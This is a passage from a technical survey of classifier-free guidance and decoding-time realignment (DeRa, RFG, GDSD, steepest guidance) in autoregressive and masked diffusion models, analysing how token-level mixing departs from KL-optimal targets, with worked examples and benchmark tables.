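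The second test used summaries of Reddit posts and a learned reward. The values of γ were 0.5, 0.67, 1, 2, 5 and 10, which correspond to KL coefficients β from 0.2 down to 0.01. A larger language model, PaLM 2, judged summaries of 1,000 posts. DeRa and the retrained models had similar win rates, even at γ above 1, and both improved on the original model, trained at β = 0.1, when the KL penalty was weaker.

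Liu and colleagues also measured how often each model gave the human-preferred summary in a pair the higher average log-probability per token. DeRa's approximation matched retraining closely at small γ, but the gap widened as γ increased, as the theory predicts. A win rate can miss this gap. In the two-token example, the average reward is 0.184 for the aligned model, 0.280 for token mixing at γ = 2 and 0.348 for the exact mixture. Both kinds of mixing improve on the aligned model, so comparing average quality would show the same trend for both.

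DeRa can still help choose a KL coefficient with little compute. For Zephyr-7b, a chat model trained at β = 0.1, a sweep over γ suggested that a stronger penalty would lower its score only slightly on MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored from 1 to 10. Liu and colleagues then retrained the model at β = 0.2, which corresponds to γ = 0.5.

| Model | MT-Bench | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
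| Original, β = 0.1 | 7.37 | 12.74% |
| Retrained, β = 0.2 | 7.23 | 30.02% |

The model scored 36.47% on GSM8K before alignment, so the weaker alignment preserved much more of its mathematical ability. Both rows are for trained models, so they confirm that the sweep pointed to a useful coefficient but don't show that DeRa's texts match those of the retrained model.

At high γ the text can break down. Zephyr's warnings against making a fake credit card began to run words together at γ = 10. Part of the problem is that raising the ratio of the two models' probabilities to the power γ can give a very unlikely token a huge weight. Suppose a token has probability 0.0001 under the reference and 0.001 under the aligned model. At γ = 10 its weight is 0.0001 × 10¹⁰, or a million, while a token to which both models give 0.9 has a weight of 0.9. A small error in a rare token's probability can therefore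 determine which token is sampled.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, provide more evidence that extrapolation is useful by applying DeRa at γ = 2 to models trained with DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with an automatic judge, the win rate rose from 26.2% to 36.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 45.5% to 58.0% for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 11.6% to 19.8% for a 3B model, but fell from 15.6% to 9.9% for a 1.5B model. On a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, the DeRa scores of the two smallest models are identical to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. None of these comparisons includes a model retrained at half the KL coefficient.

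### Distilling the mixture

DeRa runs two models for every token, which doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Averaging the weights of the two models would avoid this, but Liu and colleagues found that it reduced performance. Zhu and colleagues instead train one model to imitate the mixed next-token distribution. Their model therefore learns the token-level approximation that this distribution provides.

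The main test used reasoning models, which often write far more than a problem requires. The reference was a 1.5B-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The aligned model was DeepScaleR, made by training that reference on mathematics for 3,800 GPU-hours. Distillation took only 200 steps. The table gives accuracy on two sets of problems and the reduction in tokens relative to the reference.

| γ | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Fewer tokens |
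|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 30.00% | 80.23% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 38.33% | 83.70% | 17.4% |
| 1 (DeepScaleR) | 37.50% | 85.20% | 33.9% |
| 1.5 | 41.25% | 85.20% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 37.50% | 84.98% | 42.1% |
| 5 | 31.25% | 83.95% | 47.8% |
| 10 | 29.58% | 81.58% | 50.8% |

Extrapolation kept shortening the answers, but accuracy peaked near γ = 1.5. If correctness had been the reward and the mixture had been KL-optimal, accuracy could not have fallen as γ rose. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points there mean little, but accuracy on MATH-500 also fell. The limit of 16,384 tokens per answer may explain some of the early gains. The reference model used 12,602 tokens on average on AIME 2024, so it probably reached the limit on many problems.

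Zhu and colleagues also repeated the procedure at γ = 2, with the first student in place of the aligned model. Doubling a log-ratio twice multiplies it by four, so if each student matched its teacher exactly, the second would behave like a mixture at γ = 4. But the second student wrote 54.6% fewer tokens than the reference, a larger reduction than at γ = 10, and scored 29.17% on AIME 2024. A third round raised the reduction to 60.5% but lowered the score to 14.58%. Evidently the students did not copy their teachers exactly, and the errors accumulated.

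A second method keeps γ adjustable within one model. It adds a trainable copy of the bottom layer, passes the input through both versions, and mixes the resulting logits. Zhu and colleagues trained the extra layer on short solutions, so that a higher γ gave shorter reasoning. With a 7B model, a negative γ gave longer reasoning and raised accuracy by nearly 4% on average over three mathematics benchmarks. In the formula, a negative γ reverses the sign of the reward, which moves sampling away from brevity. The extra layer learned from examples rather than a reward, so "brevity" here is only the implicit reward that any pair of models defines.

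### Guidance from prompts

Classifier-free guidance for text uses the same mixture, but takes both distributions from one model. The distribution with the prompt replaces the aligned model, and the distribution without it replaces the reference. *Stay on Topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez et al., 2023) applied this to language models. The target over whole texts is the gamma-powered distribution, but guidance mixes logits token by token, so it misses this target in the same way as DeRa.

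Guidance is still far less common for text than for images. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2026) reports that it does not reliably improve models that answer questions about images. Instruction-tuned models are also always trained with a prompt, so an empty prompt is unlike their training inputs. Li and colleagues therefore replace the empty prompt with the original question plus a request for a wrong answer.

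By Bayes' rule, the ratio of an answer's probabilities under these two prompts is proportional to the model's own estimate of the odds that the answer is correct. Guidance with this pair would therefore target a KL-optimal distribution for the log-odds of correctness, which is closer to a goal that people care about than how distinctive an answer is of a prompt. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues use the contrast in reinforcement learning rather than for sampling. They give tokens with a larger KL divergence between the two next-token distributions a larger share of the credit or blame for the final reward. Token mixing also has a large normaliser at these positions.

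### Weighting guidance by reward

Peysakhovich and Berman (2026), in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, look ahead with a model that takes the properties of the finished text as its condition. Let z be a list of such properties, and let the reward r(z) depend only on them. If the base model π writes the rest of the text, Bayes' rule gives the expected reward after token a as

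Q(s, a) = Σ_z r(z) π(z|s) × π(a|z, s)/π(a|s).

Guidance uses the last ratio, with z as the condition. Peysakhovich and Berman target π(a|s) Q(s, a)^γ, which generalises the method that Frans and colleagues used for good and bad actions. A new reward function only changes the weights in the sum, so the model needs no retraining.

Q averages the reward itself, so the target is not KL-optimal. Replacing r(z) with exp(r(z)/β) turns Q into the exponential of the soft value divided by β. Setting γ = 1 then gives exactly the KL-optimal next-token distribution. In principle, the same model could do this for every β, but a fixed log-ratio between two models cannot. This would require an accurate π(z|s) for every prefix and a sum over all combinations of properties.

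The practical method makes several approximations. It replaces the logarithm of the weighted sum by a weighted sum of logarithms,

Σ_z r̄(z) log [π(a|z, s)/π(a|s)],

where the weights r̄(z) combine reward and probability and sum to one. By Jensen's inequality this is never larger than the quantity it replaces. The approximation penalises tokens whose ratios vary a lot between outcomes. For example, suppose that two outcomes are equally likely and equally good, and a token has ratios of 1.8 and 0.2. The correct guidance is log 1 = 0, but the approximation gives −0.511, which cuts the token's weight by 40% at γ = 1.

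Peysakhovich and Berman then subtract the mean reward and divide by the standard deviation. This would remove the error in the example, since both outcomes would have zero weight. But it makes some weights negative, and Jensen's inequality no longer applies. They draw a fixed sample of property lists from real data instead of estimating π(z|s) as the text develops. They also allow only tokens from the smallest set that covers 95% of the unguided probability, because ratios with very small denominators are unreliable.

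The method was tested on molecules written as strings of characters. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters learned to generate them from 25 properties, such as molecular weight and the number of rings. Over 99% of its molecules were chemically valid. The 24 reward functions represented trade-offs that a medicinal chemist might face. A score of 0 is the base model's average reward, and 1 is the reward for an ideal combination of properties, which may not be achievable.

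| Method | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance with 2 property lists | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Guidance with 8 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Guidance with 64 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Reinforcement learning, 500 steps | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1,000 steps | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,000 steps | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Conditioning on the ideal properties | 0.73 | 0.78 |

With 64 property lists, guidance nearly matched the median score of the longest training runs, and its molecules remained diverse. Reinforcement learning had a higher mean score, partly because one run reached 2.84 by making molecules unlike any in the data. Guidance did much better than reinforcement learning on the trade-off between solubility and permeability (0.39 against 0.04) and much worse on large ring-shaped molecules (0.21 against 0.77).

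When the ideal properties are known, conditioning on them directly is usually better, but it failed when the ideal combination was rare in the data. For one such reward, it scored −0.14, below the base model, while guidance scored 0.59.

Guidance takes a lot of compute because the model must run separately on each property list for every token. Raising γ from 2 to 8 made no further difference to the reward, possibly because the restriction to likely tokens limits how far guidance can move the text. The experiment also does not test KL-optimality, because the two methods did not share a value of β. Peysakhovich and Berman chose the training settings, including the KL penalty, separately for each reward to get the highest stable score.

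Guidance also helped training. Reinforcement learning improved much faster after 50 steps of imitating the guided model. Longer imitation added little benefit and eventually made training diverge. Repeating the imitation during reinforcement learning was unstable, probably because the property-conditioned model no longer described the molecules that the new model was producing.

### Images as sequences of tokens

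Guidance is standard in autoregressive image models. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation*, studied three of them, LlamaGen, Lumina-mGPT 2.0 and Emu3. At γ = 1, greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest logit, produced images of almost a single colour. The textures became overly complicated when they instead took the token with the largest difference between conditional and unconditional logits, which is the limit of very strong guidance.

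The single-colour images come from the model's tendency to repeat earlier tokens. Zhou and colleagues filled the first 20% of an image with copies of one token and let the model continue greedily. The table shows how many of the remaining tokens matched that token.

| Model | With the text prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Emu3 | 54.8% | 51.7% |
| LlamaGen | 75.2% | 74.6% |
| Lumina-mGPT 2.0 | 73.3% | 68.0% |

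The prompt hardly changes the tendency to repeat, so subtracting the unconditional logits removes much of that tendency and leaves the information from the prompt.

Zhou and colleagues prove that this behaviour occurs in a transformer with one attention layer. Each training image is a plain background with a small block of tokens for the object named in the prompt. After training, the average loss is close to zero, but greedy decoding at γ = 1 produces only background. With a suitable constant guidance scale, the model reproduces the image exactly. Guidance only has to change the first token of the object, because the model then repeats that token until the block is complete.

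Zhou and colleagues conclude that the repetition does not come from a failure of pretraining. But the trained model makes a serious error at one position despite its low average loss. In their data, the object always starts at a fixed position, so an exact model would be certain of the object token there. The trained model ranks the background token first, so it gives the object token a probability of at most one half. One such error among T tokens adds only about 1/T to the average loss.

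In this example, guidance therefore corrects errors in the model's probabilities instead of increasing a reward. If the object in the prompt appears in a fraction f of all images, every correct image is 1/f times as likely with the prompt as without it. The log-ratio reward is the same for all of them, so the gamma-powered distribution equals the conditional distribution at every γ. With exact probabilities, greedy decoding at γ = 1 would already produce an image containing the object.

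Greedy decoding also exaggerates the problem in real models. The most likely patch next to sky is more sky, so greedy decoding keeps choosing sky where sampling would eventually produce a bird. On DPG-Bench, which tests whether images match long prompts, guided Lumina-mGPT 2.0 scored 52.3 with greedy decoding and 84.3 with ordinary sampling. For Emu3, the scores were 76.7 and 80.6.

Because the two sets of logits have so much in common, Zhou and colleagues could reuse the attention weights from the conditional run for the unconditional one in about half of the layers, after removing the text tokens. This cut attention computation by about 25%. With ordinary sampling, the DPG-Bench score fell from 80.6 to 80.4 for Emu3 and from 84.3 to 83.7 for Lumina-mGPT 2.0.

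## Language models that fill in masked text

Diffusion language models such as LLaDA and Dream start with every token masked, then reveal tokens in any order until none is masked. Guidance in these models does not reach its target distribution because, like token mixing in left-to-right models, it leaves out the weight of the possible continuations. It can also change how fast tokens are revealed and in what order.

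### Masking as noise

The forward process independently replaces each token with a mask, with a probability m that rises from 0 to 1. The network takes the partly masked text and predicts a distribution for every hidden token. Training draws m at random and minimises the log-loss on the hidden tokens, divided by m (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *RFG*). The average of this loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, so it serves the same purpose as the ELBO.

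At each step, a sampler picks some hidden positions and draws their tokens from the network's predictions, independently given the visible text. If the only possible texts were AA and BB, each equally likely, revealing both tokens at once would produce AB or BA half the time, while revealing them one at a time never would. Schiff, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models*, add that a masked model cannot revise a token once it is visible, which makes it harder to steer than a model that can keep editing.

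### Mixing probabilities or rates

Schiff and colleagues apply guidance to each hidden token separately. At each step, a hidden token either stays masked or takes a value. The guided probabilities of these outcomes follow the same formula as in left-to-right models, with a separate normaliser for each token.

An earlier method, from Nisonoff and colleagues, does the same with transition rates, the chances per unit of time that a mask turns into v. If the unguided sampler reveals a hidden token at rate λ, the guided rate for v is

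λ p(v|visible, c)^γ p(v|visible)^(1−γ).

The two methods agree in the limit of small steps. *VGAS* (2026) describes a similar choice for guidance with an explicit reward, where some methods adjust the transition rates and others adjust the logits of the unmasked tokens.

He, Rojas and Tao (2026), in *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, prove that guided rates produce exactly the gamma-powered distribution p★ when the text is a single token. With two tokens the output is instead

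constant × p★(x₁, x₂) × [1/N(x₁) + 1/N(x₂)].

Here N(x₁) is the sum of p(v|x₁, c)^γ p(v|x₁)^(1−γ) over all values v of the second token, the same normaliser as in left-to-right mixing. N(x₂) is its counterpart when the second token is filled in first, so the two terms correspond to the two possible orders.

The earlier two-token example shows the effect at γ = 2, with the aligned model as the conditional one.

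| Text | Exact mixture | First position first | Second position first | Guided rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.646 | 0.575 |
| AB | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| BA | 0.189 | 0.250 | 0.199 | 0.223 |
| BB | 0.189 | 0.250 | 0.149 | 0.196 |

Revealing the positions in one order makes AA too rare, and the other order makes it too common. Guided rates reveal the second position first in 54% of runs, because the two models' predictions differ more at that position and its rates have a larger sum.

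He and colleagues also tested texts of five tokens. In one class, each token is 0, 1 or 2, and in the other, each token is 2, 3 or 4. The condition selects the second class. The classes share only the text 22222, so the gamma-powered distribution gives the other 242 texts of the second class equal probability at every γ.

Guidance does not, because a single 2 is no evidence for either class, while a 3 or a 4 identifies the class. If the classes are equally common, the first revealed token under guidance at γ = 2 is a 2 with probability 1/5 instead of about 1/3. Guidance keeps lowering the probability of 2 until a 3 or a 4 appears, and then has no effect. The table gives the probability of each individual text, in thousandths.

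| Number of 2s in the text | KL-optimal | Guidance, one token at a time | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.12 | 4.94 | 4.98 |
| 1 | 4.12 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| 2 | 4.12 | 4.03 | 4.02 |
| 3 | 4.12 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| 4 | 4.12 | 2.28 | 2.21 |
| 5 | 2.06 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The third column is calculated from exact probabilities, while the measurements come from a small trained network and a 50-step sampler. The two sets of values agree so closely that training error cannot be the main reason for the shortage of texts with many 2s.

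### Guidance that reveals text too fast

Guided rates have another flaw, which Rojas, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion*, identify and correct. The guided rates for one hidden token add up to λN instead of λ, where N is the normaliser for that token. For γ > 1, N is at least 1, so guidance speeds up unmasking as well as changing which token appears. For a single token, if the unguided sampler would leave it masked with probability m, the guided sampler leaves it masked with probability

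m^N.

N can be very large. Suppose that the values a token can take in the chosen class occur in no other class, and that the chosen class makes up a tenth of the data. Then N is 100 at γ = 3. When the unguided sampler has a 1% chance of having revealed the token, the guided sampler has a 63% chance. With exact simulation, a one-token text would still follow the right distribution. But a practical sampler takes finite steps, so it would reveal many tokens in the same step, each without regard to the others.

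The correction is to normalise over the possible tokens and keep the unguided speed:

rate for v = λ × softmax over v of [γ log p(v|visible, c) + (1−γ) log p(v|visible)].

This fix requires changing one line of code. Samplers that reveal a set number of tokens per step and mix only the logits do not have the flaw.

Rojas and colleagues measured the gain on GenEval with two image models that generate masked tokens. The table gives overall scores.

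| Model and γ | Guided rates | Normalised rates |
|---|---|---|
| Show-o, 2 | 53.73 | 56.42 |
| Show-o, 4 | 52.84 | 62.46 |
| Show-o, 8 | 43.96 | 63.39 |
| Meissonic, 3 | 43.1 | 40.8 |
| Meissonic, 6 | 28.5 | 45.9 |
| Meissonic, 9 | 19.9 | 44.7 |

With each method at its best setting, normalisation added 9.7 points for Show-o and 2.8 for Meissonic. Its main benefit is that it stops strong guidance from ruining the images. It also improved LLaDA's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, at every guidance scale tested. It made little difference on small molecules, where the model replaced tokens with random ones instead of masks.

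Normalising the rates does not restore the KL-optimal target. In the two-token example, it makes both orders equally likely, which gives AA a probability of 0.570 instead of 0.614. In their two-token proof, Rojas and colleagues treat this average over orders as the gamma-powered distribution, but the two are not equal in general.

### Early and late guidance

When γ changes during sampling, the model fills in each token using the value of γ at that step. Rojas and colleagues work out the resulting distribution for two tokens. If γ changes halfway through an evenly paced schedule, the model fills in both tokens before the change in a quarter of runs, both after it in another quarter, and one before and one after in the remaining half.

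Some runs in the example have one early and one late token, with either position equally likely to come first. In these runs, guidance at γ = 2 on the early token alone lowers the probability of AB from 5% to 3.8%, while guidance on the late token alone lowers it to 0.9%. Neither A nor B is bad by itself, so guidance can do much more to prevent AB once one of them is visible.

The formula gives the output distribution but does not show that early guidance harms quality. The evidence for harm comes mainly from ImageNet, where Rojas and colleagues generated 10,000 images per setting. Increasing guidance over time improved FID, and a gradual increase worked better than a sudden one. Decreasing guidance made FID worse. Guidance schedules for ordinary image diffusion show the same pattern. One version of the paper's abstract states that late guidance improves quality, but the ICLR 2026 abstract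 of *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* claims only that it has "a larger effect".

### Reward-Free Guidance

Reward-Free Guidance (RFG), by Chen, Xu and colleagues, mixes a reference model q with a model p that has had further training. It is meant to replace a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Process reward models are hard to train for masked text because the unfinished solutions have gaps in arbitrary places.

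The derivation assigns a reward to the whole path from the fully masked text to the finished one:

r(path) = β log [p(path)/q(path)].

The probability of a path is the product of its step probabilities, so this reward is a sum of step log-ratios. Now stop partway and compute the soft value, β log E[exp(r/β)], averaging over the ways in which q could finish. The average ratio p/q over the remaining steps is exactly 1, because q cancels and the probabilities under p sum to one. The soft value is therefore the sum of the log-ratios so far, and each step adds

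β log [p(next text|current text) / q(next text|current text)].

RFG treats this as the reward for the step and uses it to reweight p, which gives p^γ q^(1−γ) at each step. (Chen, Xu and colleagues write w for γ − 1.)

The ratio can be a valid reward for a partly masked text under strict conditions. Suppose p is the KL-optimal model for some reward on finished texts, both models predict exactly, and both reveal one token at a time in random order. The probability of a path given its finished text is then the same under both models, so it cancels in the ratio. The running sum therefore equals the soft value of the visible text at the β used in training, up to a constant.

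Practical samplers break these conditions when they reveal several tokens at once or reveal the highest-confidence tokens first. The same finished text can then receive different rewards depending on how the sampler reached it.

Even under ideal conditions, the step rewards are correct only for the original β, as with left-to-right token mixing. This is easy to miss because the term called a "normalizing constant" in the derivation depends on the partly masked text. So although each RFG step looks like a reward-weighted step, RFG does not sample from the KL-optimal distribution over finished texts at β/γ.

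Any two models have a log-ratio, so the algebra cannot show that this particular log-ratio rewards correct reasoning. Some of the enhanced models had learned only from example answers, so there was no reward to recover. Chen, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover RFG's success with these models.

The tests of RFG used two sets of mathematics problems and two of programming problems, with the base version of LLaDA or Dream as the reference. Each cell gives the enhanced model's accuracy in per cent without RFG, then with it.

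| Enhanced model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B Instruct | 79.8 → 81.3 | 38.4 → 39.6 | 45.1 → 47.6 | 49.8 → 50.6 |
| Dream 7B Instruct | 80.9 → 82.1 | 43.6 → 46.4 | 62.2 → 65.2 | 64.6 → 70.4 |
| d1-LLaDA | 82.5 → 84.7 | 38.8 → 41.6 | not reported | not reported |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 81.6 → 82.1 | 42.4 → 44.4 | not reported | not reported |
| DiffuCoder | not reported | not reported | 69.5 → 78.7 | 72.8 → 74.3 |

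Every result improved, but many of the gains are small. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a gain of 2.5 points is four more problems solved. In the two cases with the largest gains, DiffuCoder on HumanEval and Dream on MBPP, simply averaging the two models' logits (γ = 0.5) also beat the enhanced model, scoring 73.2 and 69.6. Chen, Xu and colleagues suggest that training had gone too far in these cases and that a γ between 0 and 1 partly reverses it, which would mean that the largest gains came from weakening the implicit reward.

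The averaged model was also the control for RFG's extra compute, since both methods run two networks. It is a weak control because averaging pulls the answers towards a less capable model. On GSM8K it scored 11 to 14 points below the enhanced models. A stronger control would have used the same compute to generate a second answer from the enhanced model.

### Training without a sequence likelihood

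Training a masked model towards the KL-optimal distribution is difficult because the probability of a finished text is a sum over exponentially many orders of revealing it. Many methods use the ELBO in place of this probability. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (*GDSD*, 2026) identify two biases that result. First, the gap between the ELBO and the true likelihood distorts the ratio of new to old likelihoods that reinforcement learning uses. Second, the training texts come from a decoder that may keep its most confident tokens or work block by block, so they do not follow the distribution that the ELBO describes.

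Their method, Guided Denoiser Self-Distillation (GDSD), starts from the objective

E_π[ψ A(x)] − KL(π‖π_old) − b KL(π‖π_ref).

A is the reward minus its average, ψ sets the strength of guidance, and π_old is the model before the update. (Tang and colleagues write β for b.) Setting the derivative to zero gives

π★ ∝ π_old^(1/(1+b)) π_ref^(b/(1+b)) exp[ψA/(1+b)].

Tang and colleagues give slightly different exponents, 1−b and b, and leave ψA undivided. For small b, repeating either update exactly would converge to the same distribution, proportional to π_ref exp(ψA/b). This is the KL-optimal distribution with KL coefficient b/ψ.

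Masking does not depend on the reward, so the target for finished texts also determines the right distribution over completions of any partly masked text. This distribution is the mixture of the old and reference models, multiplied by exp(ψA) and normalised for the visible text. GDSD trains the network to match the logarithm of this "teacher" under a squared loss. Computing the normaliser would require summing over every completion, so the simplest version drops it. Another version subtracts the average log-probability over the vocabulary for each token, which cancels any constant.

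The loss avoids both biases because it contains no likelihood ratio. However, the hidden tokens depend on one another under the teacher, through the reward of the whole text. The network predicts them independently, so it generally cannot match the teacher exactly when more than one token is hidden.

The results average three generation lengths. The baseline column shows the best ELBO-based method for each task.

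| Model and task | Before training | Best baseline | GDSD | GDSD, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B, Sudoku | 8.5 | 71.8 | 81.3 | 91.4 |
| Dream-7B, Countdown | 11.2 | 66.8 | 67.5 | 83.5 |
| LLaDA-8B, Sudoku | 15.7 | 86.0 | 89.4 | 91.0 |
| LLaDA-8B, Countdown | 18.7 | 81.0 | 83.1 | 80.4 |
| LLaDA-8B, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.2 | 85.4 | 84.0 |
| LLaDA-8B, MATH-500 | 37.0 | 39.5 | 40.6 | 40.1 |

Tang and colleagues conclude from the LLaDA results that the missing normaliser hardly matters. On Dream, however, centring the log-probabilities added 10 points on Sudoku and 16 on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle.

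Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Tilt Matching*, ask less of the network. They want only the correct distribution for each hidden token, which is all that a sampler needs if it reveals one token at a time. Their method raises 1/β in small steps of size h. At each step it samples finished texts from the current model, masks them at random, and trains the network to predict the hidden tokens, with each text weighted by exp(hr). The best prediction for value v at position i is

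E[exp(hr) × 1(xᵢ = v) | visible] / E[exp(hr) | visible],

where 1(xᵢ = v) is 1 if the token is v and 0 otherwise. This is the exact KL-optimal prediction, including the weight of the completions that guidance leaves out. In the two-token example, this method would learn the correct probability of A in the first position.

The weights can vary so much that a few texts dominate training. The small steps help, as does a correction that replaces part of each observed token's weight with the current model's prediction. The observed token then has weight exp(hr) − 1, which is negative for a text with negative reward, so training pushes the model away from that text. This partly answers Tang and colleagues' objection that purely exponential weights make little use of bad samples.

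Discrete Tilt Matching removes the bias that comes from using the ELBO as a likelihood in a reward objective. It does not automatically remove the mismatch with the decoder, because its proof assumes that the finished texts follow the current model's own distribution. If another decoder supplies them, training reweights that decoder's distribution instead. Chen, Wang and colleagues applied it to LLaDA-8B-Instruct and report strong gains on Sudoku and Countdown and competitive results on MATH-500 and GSM8K. *Discrete Adjoint Matching*, which is for models defined by transition rates, also estimates the optimal solution directly.

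## What guidance improves when it misses the optimum

A sampler can miss the optimum of an objective and still improve on the model it started from. In Bradley and Nakkiran's Gaussian example (conditional variance 1, unconditional variance 2), we can calculate this improvement exactly. The table shows changes from plain conditional sampling, with the log-ratio as the reward, the conditional model as the reference and β = 1/(γ−1).

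| γ | Distribution | Gain in average reward | KL divergence | Gain in objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | KL-optimal | 0.125 | 0.097 | 0.077 |
| 3 | Guided DDPM | 0.153 | 0.168 | 0.069 |
| 3 | Guided DDIM | 0.188 | 0.318 | 0.028 |
| 10 | KL-optimal | 0.205 | 0.443 | 0.155 |
| 10 | Guided DDPM | 0.224 | 0.678 | 0.148 |
| 10 | Guided DDIM | 0.250 | 2.620 | −0.042 |

Both guided samplers raise the reward more than the optimum does, but also have a larger divergence. Stochastic guidance still achieves at least 90% of the possible gain in the objective. Deterministic guidance at γ = 10 does worse on the objective than no guidance, even though its reward is almost at the maximum.

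### The average reciprocal

Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, prove that guidance improves one quantity. It lowers the average of 1/p(c|x), where p(c|x) is the probability that a perfect classifier gives to the intended class. The theorem assumes exact scores, a class with positive probability, and the stochastic sampler with infinitely small steps, stopped just before the noise reaches zero. Unlike earlier results for Gaussians or separate classes, it makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

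The proof depends on a special property of the reciprocal. Under plain conditional sampling, a noisy image xₜ has completions distributed as p(x₀|xₜ) p(c|x₀)/pₜ(c|xₜ). Averaging 1/p(c|x₀) over them cancels the classifier's probability for the clean image and leaves 1/pₜ(c|xₜ). The expected final cost is therefore available at every noise level, and its gradient is

−(s_c − s_u) / pₜ(c|xₜ),

where s_c and s_u are the conditional and unconditional scores. Guidance pushes the sample along s_c − s_u, exactly opposite to this gradient, so each small push lowers the expected cost. Adding up the effects along the guided path gives a total reduction of

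η ∫ g² E[‖s_c − s_u‖² / pₜ(c|xₜ)] dt.

This can't be negative. The result holds for every starting noise, averaged over the fresh noise the sampler adds later. It compares guided with unguided sampling and does not show that more guidance is always better.

A lower average reciprocal does not imply a higher average probability. Suppose that half of the unguided samples have a classifier probability of 1 and half have 0.05, while all guided samples have 0.2. Guidance then lowers the average reciprocal from 10.5 to 5, but it also lowers the average probability from 0.525 to 0.2 and the average log-probability, which is the reward in the KL-regularised problem, from −1.50 to −1.61. The average probability is never below one divided by the average reciprocal, so the theorem does imply that guidance raises this lower limit.

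The reciprocal also gives very large weight to rare failures. In the earlier example with clusters N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), the reciprocal averages 2 over conditional samples from the left cluster, although it is close to 1 for nearly all of them. Half of the excess over 1 comes from samples beyond x = 3, which occur about once in a billion draws. Guidance could therefore lower the average substantially without visibly changing typical samples.

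Jiao and colleagues tested the prediction on a one-dimensional mixture and on 20,000 ImageNet samples, using the Inception v3 classifier to score the ImageNet samples. The average reciprocal of the classifier probability fell as guidance increased, but at every guidance strength some samples had a lower classifier probability than their unguided counterparts.

### Steepest guidance

Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Steepest Guidance*, start from a chosen reward r and ask which small push raises its average fastest for a given divergence. The answer is a push of

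λ g² ∇E[r(x₀) | xₜ],

where λ sets the strength. This follows the average reward of the completions, whereas the KL-optimal sampler follows their soft value. The average is easier to estimate because it has no logarithm outside it, so a few exact completions give an unbiased estimate of its gradient.

Let Γ be the squared gradient, multiplied by g² and accumulated along the guided paths. The average reward rises by λΓ, and the KL divergence between guided and unguided paths is λ²Γ/2. The divergence between finished samples is no larger than the divergence between paths, so the KL-regularised objective rises by at least

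λΓ (1 − βλ/2).

Steepest guidance therefore never lowers the objective for strengths up to λ = 2/β. A Gaussian example shows that this limit is tight. If the base distribution is N(0, 1), the reward is x, and β = 1, then the output is N(λ, 1) and the gain is λ − λ²/2. The gain peaks at λ = 1, returns to zero at λ = 2, and is −1.5 at λ = 3.

The regularised version of the method removes the limit by also penalising divergence at each noise level. The gradient of that penalty involves the unknown density of the guided samples. Takakura and colleagues avoid needing this density by multiplying the variance of the sampler's noise by 1 + 2βλ and adding βλg² times the original model's score. This gives the same distribution at each noise level as using the density would. The objective improves for every λ above zero. For an ordinary average reward, and under further conditions on the distributions,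 the output also approaches the KL optimum as λ grows and sampling starts closer to pure noise. A large λ means large pushes and strong noise, so a practical sampler would need smaller steps.

In a test with clusters at −3 and 3 and a reward for positive values, steepest guidance found the correct cluster but distorted its shape, while the regularised version came close to the optimum. On images, steepest guidance raised the ImageReward score of FLUX.1 [dev] from 0.05 to 1.66, compared with 0.92 for a method that selects among candidates. That comparison used 32 images for a single prompt, and the image tests did not measure KL divergence.

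The same argument applies to CFG. For the reward −1/p(c|x), CFG pushes in the steepest direction, with strength λ = η pₜ(c|xₜ). Subtracting β times the path divergence from the reduction that Jiao and colleagues derived gives a gain of at least

∫ g² E[‖s_c − s_u‖² (η/pₜ(c|xₜ) − βη²/2)] dt.

A probability is at most 1, so the gain is never negative when η is at most 2/β. Stochastic guidance with exact scores therefore improves a KL-regularised objective whose reward is −1/p(c|x) instead of log p(c|x). The optimum for that reward is proportional to p(x|c) exp[−1/(β p(c|x))], which differs from the gamma-powered distribution.

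For the log-ratio reward there is only a conditional result. Let I(η) be the squared difference between the two scores, multiplied by g² and accumulated along paths with extra guidance η. With exact scores, a formula from Metzer and colleagues gives the change in the average log-ratio as

(½ + η) I(η) − ½ I(0).

Guidance raises the log-ratio unless it moves samples into regions where the scores agree so closely that I(η) falls below I(0)/(1+2η).

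### Predictions that break Bayes' rule

A trained network can depart from these results because its conditional and unconditional predictions may be inconsistent with each other. The log-ratio is the log-probability of the class, up to a constant, only if the unconditional density is the average of the class densities. *No Training, No Problem* (2024) states the corresponding condition for scores: the unconditional score must equal the average of the conditional scores, weighted by the probability of each class given the noisy image. A perfectly trained network would satisfy this condition, but a real one is not guaranteed to.

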